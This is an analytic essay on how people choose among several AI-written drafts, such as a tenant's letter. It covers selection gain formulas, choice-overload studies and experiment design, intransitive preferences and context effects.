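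In this example, trying each option once is best up to about five trials, or about three when most options are good and ten when most are bad. Beyond that, the best number of options to try grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials, so a person with four times as many trials should look at only about twice as many options. When most options are bad, the number grows somewhat faster because good ones are harder to find.

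This plan is fixed in advance, but a reader can adjust it as she goes. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also let their imaginary person see some results before using the remaining trials. The best strategy is then to start with many options and narrow them down, as the tenant might by skimming all sixteen letters and rereading three. The square-root rule still comes within 9% of this strategy.

Reading time, unlike trials, can be split into pieces of any size. This case follows from the formula for selection gain. The tenant's error on a letter partly averages out as she reads, so let its variance be inversely proportional to the time she spends. If she divides a fixed total time evenly among k letters, each gets 1/k of the time, and the variance of her error on each is k times what it would be if she spent all her time on one. Let C be the ratio of the variance in quality to the variance of her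 error in that extreme case. With k letters, the ratio falls to C/k, so her reliability is

a² = 1 / (1 + k/C)

and therefore

selection gain = σ × m(k) / √(1 + k/C)

When time is very short, noise dominates and k/C is much larger than 1. The gain is then approximately σ × √C × m(k)/√k. Only the last part depends on how many letters she reads:

| k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
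| m(k)/√k | 0.399 | 0.489 | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 0.251 |

The peak is at five. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote (2022) reach the same result in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, using a model in which noisy evidence about each option builds up over time. When quality is normally distributed, their formula is identical to the one above. They also show that five is best at low capacity whatever the distribution of quality, because normally distributed noise then almost entirely determines which option looks best. Their numerical searches suggest that dividing the time equally among the five is better than dividing it unequally.

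In the earlier model, someone with two trials does best to examine two options, while in the later model the best number is five however little time there is. The results differ because a trial can't be divided, whereas the later model assumes that people can divide even a second into five useful glances. Letters are more like trials, because a reader learns little from the first three words.

The number five is also less important than it sounds. Reading anywhere from three to ten letters gives at least 93% of the maximum. And noise has to be very large for five to be best at all. If the tenant's accuracy of 0.73 comes from spending two minutes on each letter, five is the best number only when she has about half a minute for the whole set. With more time she should read more of them:

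| Time for the whole set | Best number to read | Gain at that number | Gain from five | Gain from sixteen | Gain from a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 | 2.7 points | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | about 10 | 9.3 points | 8.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| 32 minutes | about 18 | 12.9 points | 10.3 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| 2 hours | about 40 | 17.2 points | 11.2 | 15.9 | 16.0 |

For very large C, Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote's rule is that the best number multiplied by its natural logarithm equals C. The rule isn't accurate enough for a case like the tenant's. For two hours, it gives 22 letters, but the exact answer is about 40.

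In this model, adding options can reduce the gain even though the errors are normal and unrelated to quality, because the noise on each letter grows with k. The earlier result that the gain never stops rising assumed that the noise did not grow. With ten minutes, the tenant gains 9.3 points from ten letters but only 5.8 if she gives each of a hundred letters six seconds. She can avoid this loss by picking ten of the hundred at random and ignoring the rest, so a long list harms her only if she feels obliged to spread her time across all of it.

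### How well people divide their attention

*Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (2022) tests the theory with 126 people who played a game about buying apricots. Each round offered 10 or 32 suppliers, and the player received between 2 and 32 coins. Each coin bought one apricot from a supplier the player chose. Players saw which apricots were good only after spending all their coins, and they then bought 100 more from one of the suppliers they had tried.

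With few coins, people tried almost as many suppliers as they had coins. With 32 coins, they tried roughly 13 and bought several apricots from each. The number of suppliers grew approximately as the number of coins to the power of 0.75, so doubling the coins multiplied the number of suppliers by about 1.7. This is faster than the square-root rule, which describes large budgets. For the budgets in the game, the best exponent was 0.88 when most suppliers were bad, 0.73 when they were mixed and 0.61 when most were good.

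People adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Their exponents were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.69, so they tried too few suppliers when good ones were rare and too many when good ones were common. They also divided their coins more evenly among suppliers than they should have. These mistakes had only a small effect on the results. Players got about 9% fewer good apricots than the best strategy would have when most suppliers were bad, and 2–3% fewer in the other two cases.

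After playing with mostly bad suppliers, people kept trying too many when the supply improved, and this habit lasted through the next block of rounds. Similarly, a tenant used to poor drafts may keep skimming long lists of them after the assistant improves, when she would do well to read a few carefully.

The game was easier than choosing a letter in that players knew exactly how many coins they had and couldn't misjudge an apricot. The results suggest that people have a reasonable sense of how to divide a budget they can see. They are weaker evidence of whether people notice how little attention they are giving to the twelfth draft on a screen.

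Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote cite Reutskaja's experiment, in which people looked at about five snacks, as a sign that people follow the theory. This is weak evidence because people's first pass left time for about five snacks whether or not five is the best number. Each look took about a third of a second, and the first pass lasted around a second and a half.

### Measuring the number examined

The easiest method is to log which drafts the selector opens. For this, the interface must show only the first line or two of each draft until she clicks on it. But hiding the text makes each draft more work to read, so she may open fewer than she would have read on an ordinary page.

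Viewing time helps to separate reading from glancing. At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, a one-page letter takes a minute or more to read, so a draft that was open for three seconds doesn't count as examined. Viewing time is a poor measure of anything beyond that. Thomas and colleagues found that people looked longer at snacks they liked, and were also more likely to choose a snack they had looked at longer, even after adjusting for how much they liked it. Someone may keep a letter open for a long time because it is good, because it is confusing or because they have stepped away.

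The same log can show how she decides to stop. Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that a satisficer should choose the last option they opened, unless they opened every option, and should be more likely to stop when the best one so far is good. If the tenant almost always sends the last letter she opened, extra drafts further down probably don't help her. If she often returns to an earlier one, she is comparing drafts. The interface can also let her mark a favourite as she reads and change it whenever she likes, as Caplin and colleagues did with their students. This reveals only the drafts that became her favourite, not those she read and rejected.

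None of these methods shows whether she took in what she read. For that, one can plant a clearly superior draft at a random position in the list and see how often people pick it. It should match the others in length and layout, so that it doesn't catch the eye. A second group of people has to go through every draft, which shows how often readers pick the planted one when they have certainly seen it. Then

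number examined = k × (pick rate in normal use) / (pick rate when people read everything)

For example, 60 people might each receive 16 letters, one of them planted, and 24 people (40%) might choose the planted letter. In the second group, 95% choose it. The estimated number of letters examined is 16 × 0.40 / 0.95, or 6.7. With 60 people, the true number could be from about 5 to 9. The method also works for satisficers, because a planted letter can't influence what someone does before she reaches it.

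Replacing 16 with 6.7 in the formula lowers the tenant's expected gain from 12.9 points to about 9.7. The gain will be somewhat higher if she skips drafts for good reasons, such as an obviously unsuitable first line. Comparing the pick rates at different positions shows where in the list drafts go unread. If people find the planted letter 90% of the time at the top of the list and 10% at the bottom, about nine readers in ten will not see a seventeenth draft added to the end.

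## Testing whether more options make choices worse

A draft that nobody reads leaves the selection gain unchanged. With choice overload, however, adding options would do harm. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they have measured different outcomes.

### What the studies measure

Suppose a tenant has sixteen drafts of a letter to choose from instead of four. She might give up and send nothing, like her letter less, regret passing over the other drafts, or send a worse letter. Only the quality of the letter she sends directly measures how well she selects.

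A longer list can make her feel worse about her choice even when the choice is better. She will usually send a better letter from the longer list, but she will also turn down better ones, which gives her more to regret. The second-best of four drafts is on average 3 points better than the mean, while the second-best of sixteen is 12.8 points better. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd mention this source of regret in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and add that long lists may raise people's expectations. They also point out that people asked how satisfied they are may be rating the option, the process of choosing it or the whole experience.

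Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and wanting to switch afterwards are interchangeable measures of overload. They respond to the number of options in similar ways, but the finding doesn't show that any of them tracks the quality of what people chose.

Choosing nothing affects the outcome, but how much harm it does depends on what happens next. Suppose that sending no letter is 30 points worse than sending an average one, because the boiler stays broken. Going from four drafts to sixteen raises the tenant's expected gain from 7.5 points to 12.9. If no tenants give up when they have four drafts, sixteen are still better on average unless more than about 13% give up when they have sixteen. But for a shopper, buying nothing may be a sensible decision to wait.

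### Jam and chocolate

The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off a jar. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought jam, compared with 30% of those who stopped at the smaller one.

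The larger display may have attracted casual tasters who never meant to buy, but that can't explain the whole difference. Of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam when there were 6 kinds and 2% when there were 24.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from 6 or 30. Those who chose from 6 rated their chocolate 6.3 out of 7 on average, and those who chose from 30 rated theirs 5.5. Offered money or a box of chocolates as payment, 48% of those who had chosen from 6 took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30. The ratings come fairly close to measuring quality, since people know how much they liked a chocolate they have eaten, but regret about the other 29 may have lowered the ratings from people who chose from 30.

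Later attempts to repeat these results failed. Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in a German supermarket and found almost no effect. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large sets of chocolates.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), with positive numbers meaning overload, so the larger sets had almost no effect on average.

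The effects of individual experiments vary widely around the average. The researchers estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they are normally distributed, about 30% of experiments have an overload effect of at least 0.2, and about 26% have an effect at least that large in the opposite direction.

Chernev and colleagues combined 99 observations from 7,202 people and looked for conditions that change the effect, which statisticians call moderators. They found four, each with a significant influence, and the overall effect of set size became significant once their model included them. Individual experiments listed by Scheibehenne and colleagues illustrate how much such conditions can matter:

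| Moderator | When overload is more likely | Example (effect in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set complexity | The options are hard to compare | Pencils described by six features: 0.81; by one feature: −0.12 |
| Decision task difficulty | The task itself is hard, for instance because time is short | Chocolates under time pressure: 1.21; without it: 0.08 |
| Preference uncertainty | People don't know what they want | Chocolates, for people who had not described their ideal one first: 0.72; for people who had: −0.36 |
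| Decision goal | People want to spend little effort | Jelly beans, picking a kind before deciding whether to buy: 0.22; deciding to buy first: −0.67 |

Some of these experiments were very small. The two figures for time pressure come from 21 people each. The experiment with jelly beans also fits its category only loosely.

Both meta-analyses can be right because they answer different questions. If half the experiments use people who know what they want and half use people who don't, a benefit in the first half can cancel the harm in the second, leaving an average effect close to zero even though set size matters in every experiment. Scheibehenne and colleagues themselves found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options.

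There are still reasons to doubt that overload is common. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared. Published experiments also showed 0.27 standard deviations more overload than unpublished ones. If journals are more likely to publish striking results, that will also affect any search for moderators in the published literature.

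Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer another explanation of the conflict. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options to a peak and then falls, and that the peak differs between people and tasks. Suppose satisfaction falls equally on both sides of the peak. An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 will then find no effect if the peak is at 15, overload if it is at 10, and a benefit from more options if it is at 20. A steeper curve with the same peak can't reverse the result. Zhang and Xu conclude that the conflicting results would be unlikely unless overload exists and its starting point varies.

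This would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no connection between the size of the large set and the amount of overload. It means a limit on the number of options taken from a study of jam or chocolate is of little use to someone setting up a selection step.

*Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes older research on information overload, which examined the quality of decisions. In 1974, Jacob Jacoby and colleagues proposed that quality rises and then falls as the total amount of information increases. Later researchers separated the number of options from the number of features described for each, and found that describing more features can improve decisions by helping people tell options apart. In the pencil experiment, people given many features became less satisfied as the set grew, so a fuller description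 might improve a tenant's choice but leave her less satisfied with it.

### How the usual test can miss overload

Most experiments that count how many people choose nothing report overload only if the count is higher with the larger set of options. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this test is too strict, because without overload fewer people should choose nothing when there are more options.

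They use the jam study as an example. Suppose every shopper has the same small chance of liking any given jam enough to buy it, and these chances are independent. If 12% buy from a set of 6, the chance per jam is about 2%, and 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%, should buy from a set of 24. If 20% bought from the larger set, that would seem to disprove overload, even though it is only half the expected share. In reality, people who dislike one jam often dislike others, so the expected figure is between 12% and 40%.

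The result also depends on which options are in the small set. If 23 of the jams are gooseberry, which few people like, and one is strawberry, which everyone likes, a small set without the strawberry will sell badly and make the large set look good. Dean and colleagues therefore recommend testing many small sets and comparing the large one with the best of them.

Their own experiment used sums written out in words, like those in Caplin's experiments, and a default option that people could take instead. The small sets had one or two sums besides the default, and the large set had twelve. On average, people took the default less often from the large set, so the usual test would have found no harm from adding options. But in 15 of the 78 small sets, people took the default significantly less often than in the large set. Someone who preferred one of those sums to the default should still prefer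 it when there are more sums on the list.

People also took the default more often with two sums than their choices with one sum could explain, so adding even a second sum caused some overload. The researchers picked the task because it was likely to produce overload, so their result is weak evidence of how often overload occurs elsewhere, but it does show that the usual test can miss it.

### Shoppers who never start looking

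The largest experiment took place on two marketplaces run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Long, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, analysed 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but not bought it within five minutes. Each then received a message recommending one to four products. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports that the message always listed the product they had asked about first, and that an algorithm chose similar products for any remaining places.

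Shoppers were most likely to buy something when the message contained two products, and less likely when it contained three or four. As much as 64% of this drop came from shoppers being less likely to click on any product at all. Shoppers who didn't click never opened a product page, so comparing those pages can't have confused them, although the message itself may have put them off.

The fall was larger for expensive products and during the working week, and smaller for clothing and accessories. Long and colleagues suggest that shoppers expected to regret a wrong choice and avoided the effort of preventing one. The experiment measured purchases, so it doesn't show whether people who bought from a longer list got something better or worse.

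Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, show mathematically how fear of regret could stop people from starting a search. In their model, a person faces n closed boxes. Opening a box has a cost c, and a prize inside is worth u. She has no idea how likely a prize is, so she acts to minimise the largest regret she could expect to have. She worries most that all the boxes are empty, which would make searching a waste, or that the only prize is in a box she wouldn't get to.

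When all the boxes cost the same, she does best either to stay away or to open them in random order until she finds a prize. Suppose she starts with probability p. If all the boxes are empty, her expected regret is p × n × c. If one contains a prize, someone who knew where it was would get u − c, whereas on average she has to open (n + 1)/2 boxes to find it. Her largest regret is smallest when both situations give the same regret, which happens when

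p = (u − c) / (u + (n − 1) × c/2)

If a good letter is worth 10 points to a tenant and she loses 1 point for each draft she opens, she starts reading 90% of the time with one draft, 78% with four and 51% with sixteen. With more than nineteen, she never starts, because she would lose more points on average finding the good letter than it is worth.

A person who simply ignored the extra boxes would not behave this way, and the model doesn't prove that the shoppers behaved this way either. But it suggests that recommending a starting point can help, as an alternative to shortening the list, because people in the model withdraw when they have no guidance on where to begin. A tenant who has just asked for drafts is also more likely to open one than a shopper is to open an unrequested message.

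### Long lists from ChatGPT

In early 2023, Kim, Kim and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they had requested recommendations from ChatGPT (*Decisions with ChatGPT*, 2023). In one study, 315 people saw a list of 3, 30 or 60 popular songs. Average satisfaction with the list rose from 4.7 out of 7 for 3 songs to 5.2 for 60, and average intention to buy one of the songs rose from 3.3 to 3.8.

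They also rated the length of the list on a scale where 4 was ideal and 7 was far too long. People were most satisfied with the list of 60 songs, even though they considered it too long, rating it 5.4.

Kim and colleagues then asked 440 people to imagine getting suggestions for places to visit in Kyoto. When the suggestions came from ChatGPT, their intention to visit was 4.8 for 3 places, 5.1 for 20 and 5.3 for 70. When the suggestions came from a friend who knew the city, it was 5.6, 5.8 and 5.2. In another study with 210 people, increasing the list from 10 places to 60 made no real difference if it came from ChatGPT, but lowered the intention to visit from 5.2 to 4.4 if it came from an online travel agent.

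The researchers suggest that people take a long list from ChatGPT as a sign of accuracy. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, and people who use AI every day may no longer be impressed by a long list. More importantly, participants only rated a list in an imagined situation. They didn't pick a song and listen to it, so the studies didn't test whether sixty options led to better choices than three.

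### Scoring the drone choices by quality

The drone-design study by Xu and colleagues had people choose among designs and measured the quality of their choices. When participants saw only performance figures, 97% found the best of two drones, 48% the best of eight and 41% the best of sixteen. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger sets exceed people's working memory and recommend limiting how many designs a tool shows at once.

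Some of this drop would occur even if skill stayed constant, because a tenant with an accuracy of 0.73 picks the better of two letters 76% of the time but the best of sixteen only about 40%.

However, the fall from two drones to eight was steeper than constant skill would produce. If the sets had been equally hard, someone who found the better of two drones 97% of the time should have found the best of eight about 90% of the time. But the two-drone problem was much easier than the problems with eight and sixteen. The better drone hovered for 429 seconds instead of 212, lifted 50 kg instead of 27 and cost less, so participants didn't have to weigh one advantage against another. In the set of eight, the best drone lifted far more than any other but was the second most expensive. In the set of sixteen, the best drone was best at hovering and lifting but cost $1,584, while a popular alternative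 cost $646.

The published tables make it possible to go beyond hit rates, because they give every drone's performance and how often participants picked it. Xu and colleagues identified the best drones with a method called TOPSIS, which compares each option with two imaginary ones, one combining the best value on every measure and the other the worst. An option scores 1 if it matches the first and 0 if it matches the second. Applying this method to all the drones, with equal weights for hover time, cost and the two measures of lift, gives the selection gain in each set:

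| Participants saw | Found the best of 8 | Found the best of 16 | Gain from 8 | Gain from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance figures | 48% | 41% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pictures | 1% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Both | 30% | 24% | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Going from eight drones to sixteen lowered the hit rate for people who saw the figures, but their gain stayed the same. For people who saw both figures and pictures, the hit rate fell while the gain rose. One reason is that the set of sixteen contained several good drones, so missing the best one reduced the gain less. In the set of eight, the best drone scored 0.82 and no other scored above 0.32.

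These gains don't prove that sixteen drones are better than eight, or even as good. The scores depend on which drones are in the set, and a participant who cared mostly about cost could reasonably disagree with the scores. Since each problem had only one set size, no analysis can separate the effect of the number of drones from the effect of the problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the study to test set size.

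### What would show real harm

Overload harms selection if people end up with worse options from a longer list than from a shorter one drawn from the same source. Less accurate judgment alone does not meet this condition. Suppose tenants gain 7.5 points by choosing among four drafts. If they judge sixteen drafts just as well, they should gain 12.9. A gain of 10 would show that they had read or judged the longer list less carefully, but they would still be better off with it. The extra twelve drafts would have done harm only if the gain fell below 7.5.

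An experiment can tell these cases apart if the number of options varies at random and someone scores the chosen options for quality:

1. Have the AI write at least a hundred drafts for each of several requests, always with the same model and instructions.
2. For each choice, pick a set size at random, such as 4, 8 or 16. Then draw that many drafts at random from the pool for that request and shuffle them. Don't give the small sets the AI's favourite drafts, or a difference in quality will look like an effect of length.
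3. Let people choose under their normal conditions, with their usual time limits and the option of rejecting every draft. Log which drafts they open.
4. Score the chosen drafts, along with a random sample from each pool. The scorer should not know which drafts people chose.
5. For each set size, subtract the average score of the random sample from the average score of the chosen drafts. The difference is the selection gain.

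For some tasks, a computer can score the options, for example by running tests on code. The selector can score letters herself some weeks later, spending half an hour on each and checking the facts. Her original ratings are unsuitable because they tend to be too high for the draft she chose.

If someone rejects every draft, the test should still count that choice and score it by the value of whatever happens instead, such as sending no letter or writing one from scratch. Leaving these cases out would bias the results towards long lists if long lists drive away the people who find choosing hardest.

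The prediction for constant noise doesn't require a separate estimate of accuracy. The gain is a × σ × m(k), and a and σ are the same for every set size, so they cancel when one gain is divided by another. People who judge eight or sixteen drafts as accurately as four should gain 1.38 times as much from eight as from four, and 1.72 times as much from sixteen. Two drafts make a poor baseline, because the gain from two is small and any error in measuring it would more than triple in the prediction for sixteen.

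These multipliers assume that quality is normally distributed. If a few drafts are far better than the rest, as in the set of eight drones, it is safer to score the whole pool and simulate the choices. The simulation adds random noise to the scores, with the noise level set so that the simulated gain from choosing among four drafts matches the real gain. The same noise level is then used to predict the gain from choosing among sixteen.

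With a tenant's accuracy of 0.73, the quality of the chosen letters has a standard deviation of about 8 points, whether the tenant chooses from four drafts or sixteen. Around 50 choices from four drafts and 50 from sixteen give a 90% chance of detecting the predicted difference of 5.4 points. With 100 of each, the measured difference will usually be within about 2.3 points of the true one. These figures assume that a different person makes each choice and that scoring errors are small. If a few people make many choices each, the test will need more choices.

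If the gain from sixteen drafts falls short of the prediction, the log of opened drafts helps explain why. Tenants who open only six of the sixteen lose most of the benefit because they don't read the other ten. Those who open all sixteen but choose no better than from four are probably reading each one too quickly. Requiring them to spend at least a minute on every draft in a second round would test this.

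## Checking whether a person's choices form an order

The calculations so far assume that the tenant's preferences put the letters in order from best to worst. Suppose instead that she prefers a firm letter to a friendly one, the friendly one to a short factual one, and the factual one to the firm one. With this preference cycle, whichever letter she sends, she would rather have sent another.

If the assistant shows her two letters at a time and keeps the winner, the sequence decides what she sends:

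| First pair | She keeps | It then meets | She sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, friendly | Firm | Factual | Factual |
| Friendly, factual | Friendly | Firm | Firm |
| Factual, firm | Factual | Friendly | Friendly |

The letter left out of the first pair always wins, so someone else who knows her preferences and chooses which pair she compares first can get any of the three letters sent, even though she makes every choice herself.

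Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people rarely compare their final choice with an option they have already rejected, so a person whose choices form a cycle probably won't notice. He describes a car buyer who adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. The total comes to $504 more than the simplest model, which the buyer may then prefer after all.

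### Noise also produces cycles

A person with a perfectly good order will sometimes choose in a cycle by mistake. Suppose the tenant's true order is A, B, C and she gets each pair right with probability p, independently. She produces a cycle if she gets only A against C wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p), or if she gets only that pair right, which has probability p(1 − p)². The two add up to

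cycle rate = p(1 − p)

Someone who picks the better option in each pair with probability 0.76, independently of their other choices, produces cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 18% of triples. Someone who picks at random produces them in 25%, so even random choices look orderly three times out of four.

This formula treats all pairs as equally hard, but A and C are further apart than their neighbours, so she gets that pair right more often. With normally distributed quality and errors, as before, the rate for three randomly drawn letters is

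cycle rate = 1/4 − 3 × arcsin(a²/2) / (2π)

| Agreement with herself | Picks the better of two | Cycles if all pairs are equally hard | Cycles among random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 21% | 18% |
| 68% | 76% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 86% | 12% | 5% |
| 90% | 93% | 7% | 1% |

Sixteen letters contain 560 triples, so if the tenant compared every pair, we would expect about 67 cycles from noise alone.

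Most of these cycles involve letters of similar quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows this for the Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced options. There, the share of triples that form cycles approaches zero as the list grows, because a longer list covers a wider range of quality. Extra drafts from one assistant mostly fall within the same range, so the tenant's rate stays at 12%.

Both formulas assume a new error in every comparison. If she instead forms one impression of each letter and sticks to it, she will never produce a cycle, however wrong her impressions are. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't prove good judgment.

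### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to find out whether some people have cyclic preferences that noise can't explain. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs looked almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by comparing the prizes. The difference in chances between a and e was obvious, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

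"Intransitivity of Preferences" (Tversky, 1969) tested whether people's choices among five gambles, a to e, could form a cycle instead of an order. Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

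Tversky tested the results for weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant by his test.

In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from a group of 36, chose between college applicants described by three scores. Their majority choices formed cycles in 31% of triples, compared with 20% expected from noise. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

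The tenant could fall into the same pattern. If firmness matters most to her but she ignores small differences in it, she might choose by warmth when two letters are about equally firm and by firmness when they differ a lot. Tversky argues that people are more likely to compare feature by feature when they see the features side by side, and to judge each option as a whole when they see one option at a time. Judging each option as a whole and comparing the totals always produces an order, but adding up advantages feature by feature may not if small differences count for disproportionately little.

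### Changing orders instead of cyclic ones

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute that such results show cyclic preferences. They give the example of a professor who ranks three places for meeting a student by how near they are to that day's classroom. On Mondays her order is A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she has a clear order every day.

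They propose a test that allows the order to change between choices. If every choice comes from some order, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A figure of 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail this test.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to the gambles data, only one of the eight students failed significantly. They also report that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the original statistics in a 1985 reanalysis and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

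They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. One student failed significantly in two of the three sets, and nobody else failed in any. That makes two failures in 54 tests, about what chance would produce at the 5% level.

Their data also show why counting cycles is a poor test. One student's choices produced 49 cycles in 200 triples, about as many as coin flips would produce, yet they fitted the changing-order model perfectly. The student whose choices did not fit the model produced 29 cycles in one of the two sets.

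However, someone who chose by flipping coins would also pass, because random choices look the same as choices made from a new order each time. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a person has a stable order to choose by. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, highlights the assumption that people draw a new order for each choice. If the tenant's order lasts all day, percentages pooled over several days may hide it, but looking at each day's choices separately can reveal it.

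Researchers still disagree about how common cyclic preferences are. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that three attempts to replicate the original pattern failed. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and report that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in the predicted way. Researchers designed the gambles in these studies to produce cycles, so ordinary letters should produce fewer.

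### An order that a scoring method can miss

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter. If a person picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they must pick A over C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both imply this, because in both models the choice rate rises with the gap in value between two options, and the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

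People can violate the strong condition while still having a clear order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives roughly the following example. A person picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A beats both B and C, but its advantage over C is harder to notice than B's. If the person compares each pair 100 times, B wins 128 times and A only 120, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. Checking whether one option beats each of the others avoids this mistake.

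### When a new option changes the ranking

Context effects are a different kind of inconsistency, in which adding an option changes how people rank the ones already there. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described one called the attraction effect. Suppose half of all tenants choose a firm letter and half a friendly one. The assistant then adds a second firm letter that is the same except for a clumsy paragraph. Hardly anyone picks the clumsy letter, but it makes the first firm letter look better, and that letter's share might rise to 60%. The standard random utility model cannot produce this rise, because in that model a new option can only take choices away from the others.

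The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is that people tend to choose options in the middle. If the assistant adds a letter that threatens to sue tomorrow, the firm letter becomes the middle option, and people may choose it more often.

Context effects matter more than cycles when an AI composes the set. The AI can produce a context effect just by adding a draft, even by accident, whereas exploiting a cycle requires a selector who has one and a sequence of pairs that fits it. An assistant that writes twelve firm letters and four friendly ones will probably include several firm letters that are slightly worse versions of another. The tenant's choices between pairs could be consistent and free of cycles, and the full set could still make her more likely to choose a firm letter.

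It is uncertain how strong the effects would be with letters. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the attraction effect appeared mostly when options were described entirely by numbers, and rarely when people saw or tried the products.

One can measure it by showing people the same two letters plus a poor copy of one of them, chosen at random, and counting how often they pick each original. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 390 choices with each version of the set, so the test suits a product with many users. A single tenant can take her two or three favourites out of the set and compare them on their own, preferably against a list of requirements she wrote before seeing any drafts. The list also helps if she would otherwise form her preferences on the spot.

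### Majorities can cycle when individuals don't

Suppose three tenants want to send a joint letter. One ranks the drafts, from best to worst, as firm, friendly, factual. Another ranks them friendly, factual, firm, and the third ranks them factual, firm, friendly. Two of the three prefer firm to friendly, two prefer friendly to factual, and two prefer factual to firm. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each tenant's preferences form an order. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

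If three people rank three letters at random, a majority cycle occurs one time in 18. Cycles are usually rarer when people share tastes, and more likely when there are more letters to rank. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, for a probabilistic model of people's preferences, that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. One letter can still beat all the others when there is a cycle among the ninth, tenth and eleventh, so this result doesn't mean that a winner almost never exists.

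Pooled votes are therefore poor evidence about whether any one person has an order.

### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

Most recent studies of people comparing AI outputs have this problem. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare six answers to each of 50 questions. Each pair of answers was judged twice, giving 30 judgments per question. The researchers counted how many of the 30 would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 when the answers came from six different models and 6.5 when they all came from one model.

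Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that people struggle to be transitive, but the two judgments of each pair came from different students. They disagreed on 14.5% of the pairs in easy questions and 33% of those in hard ones. Each disagreement forces at least one change, so disagreements account for at least 2.2 of the changes on easy questions and 5.0 on hard ones. The remaining changes, almost none on easy questions and at most about 1.5 on hard ones, could also come from differences between students.

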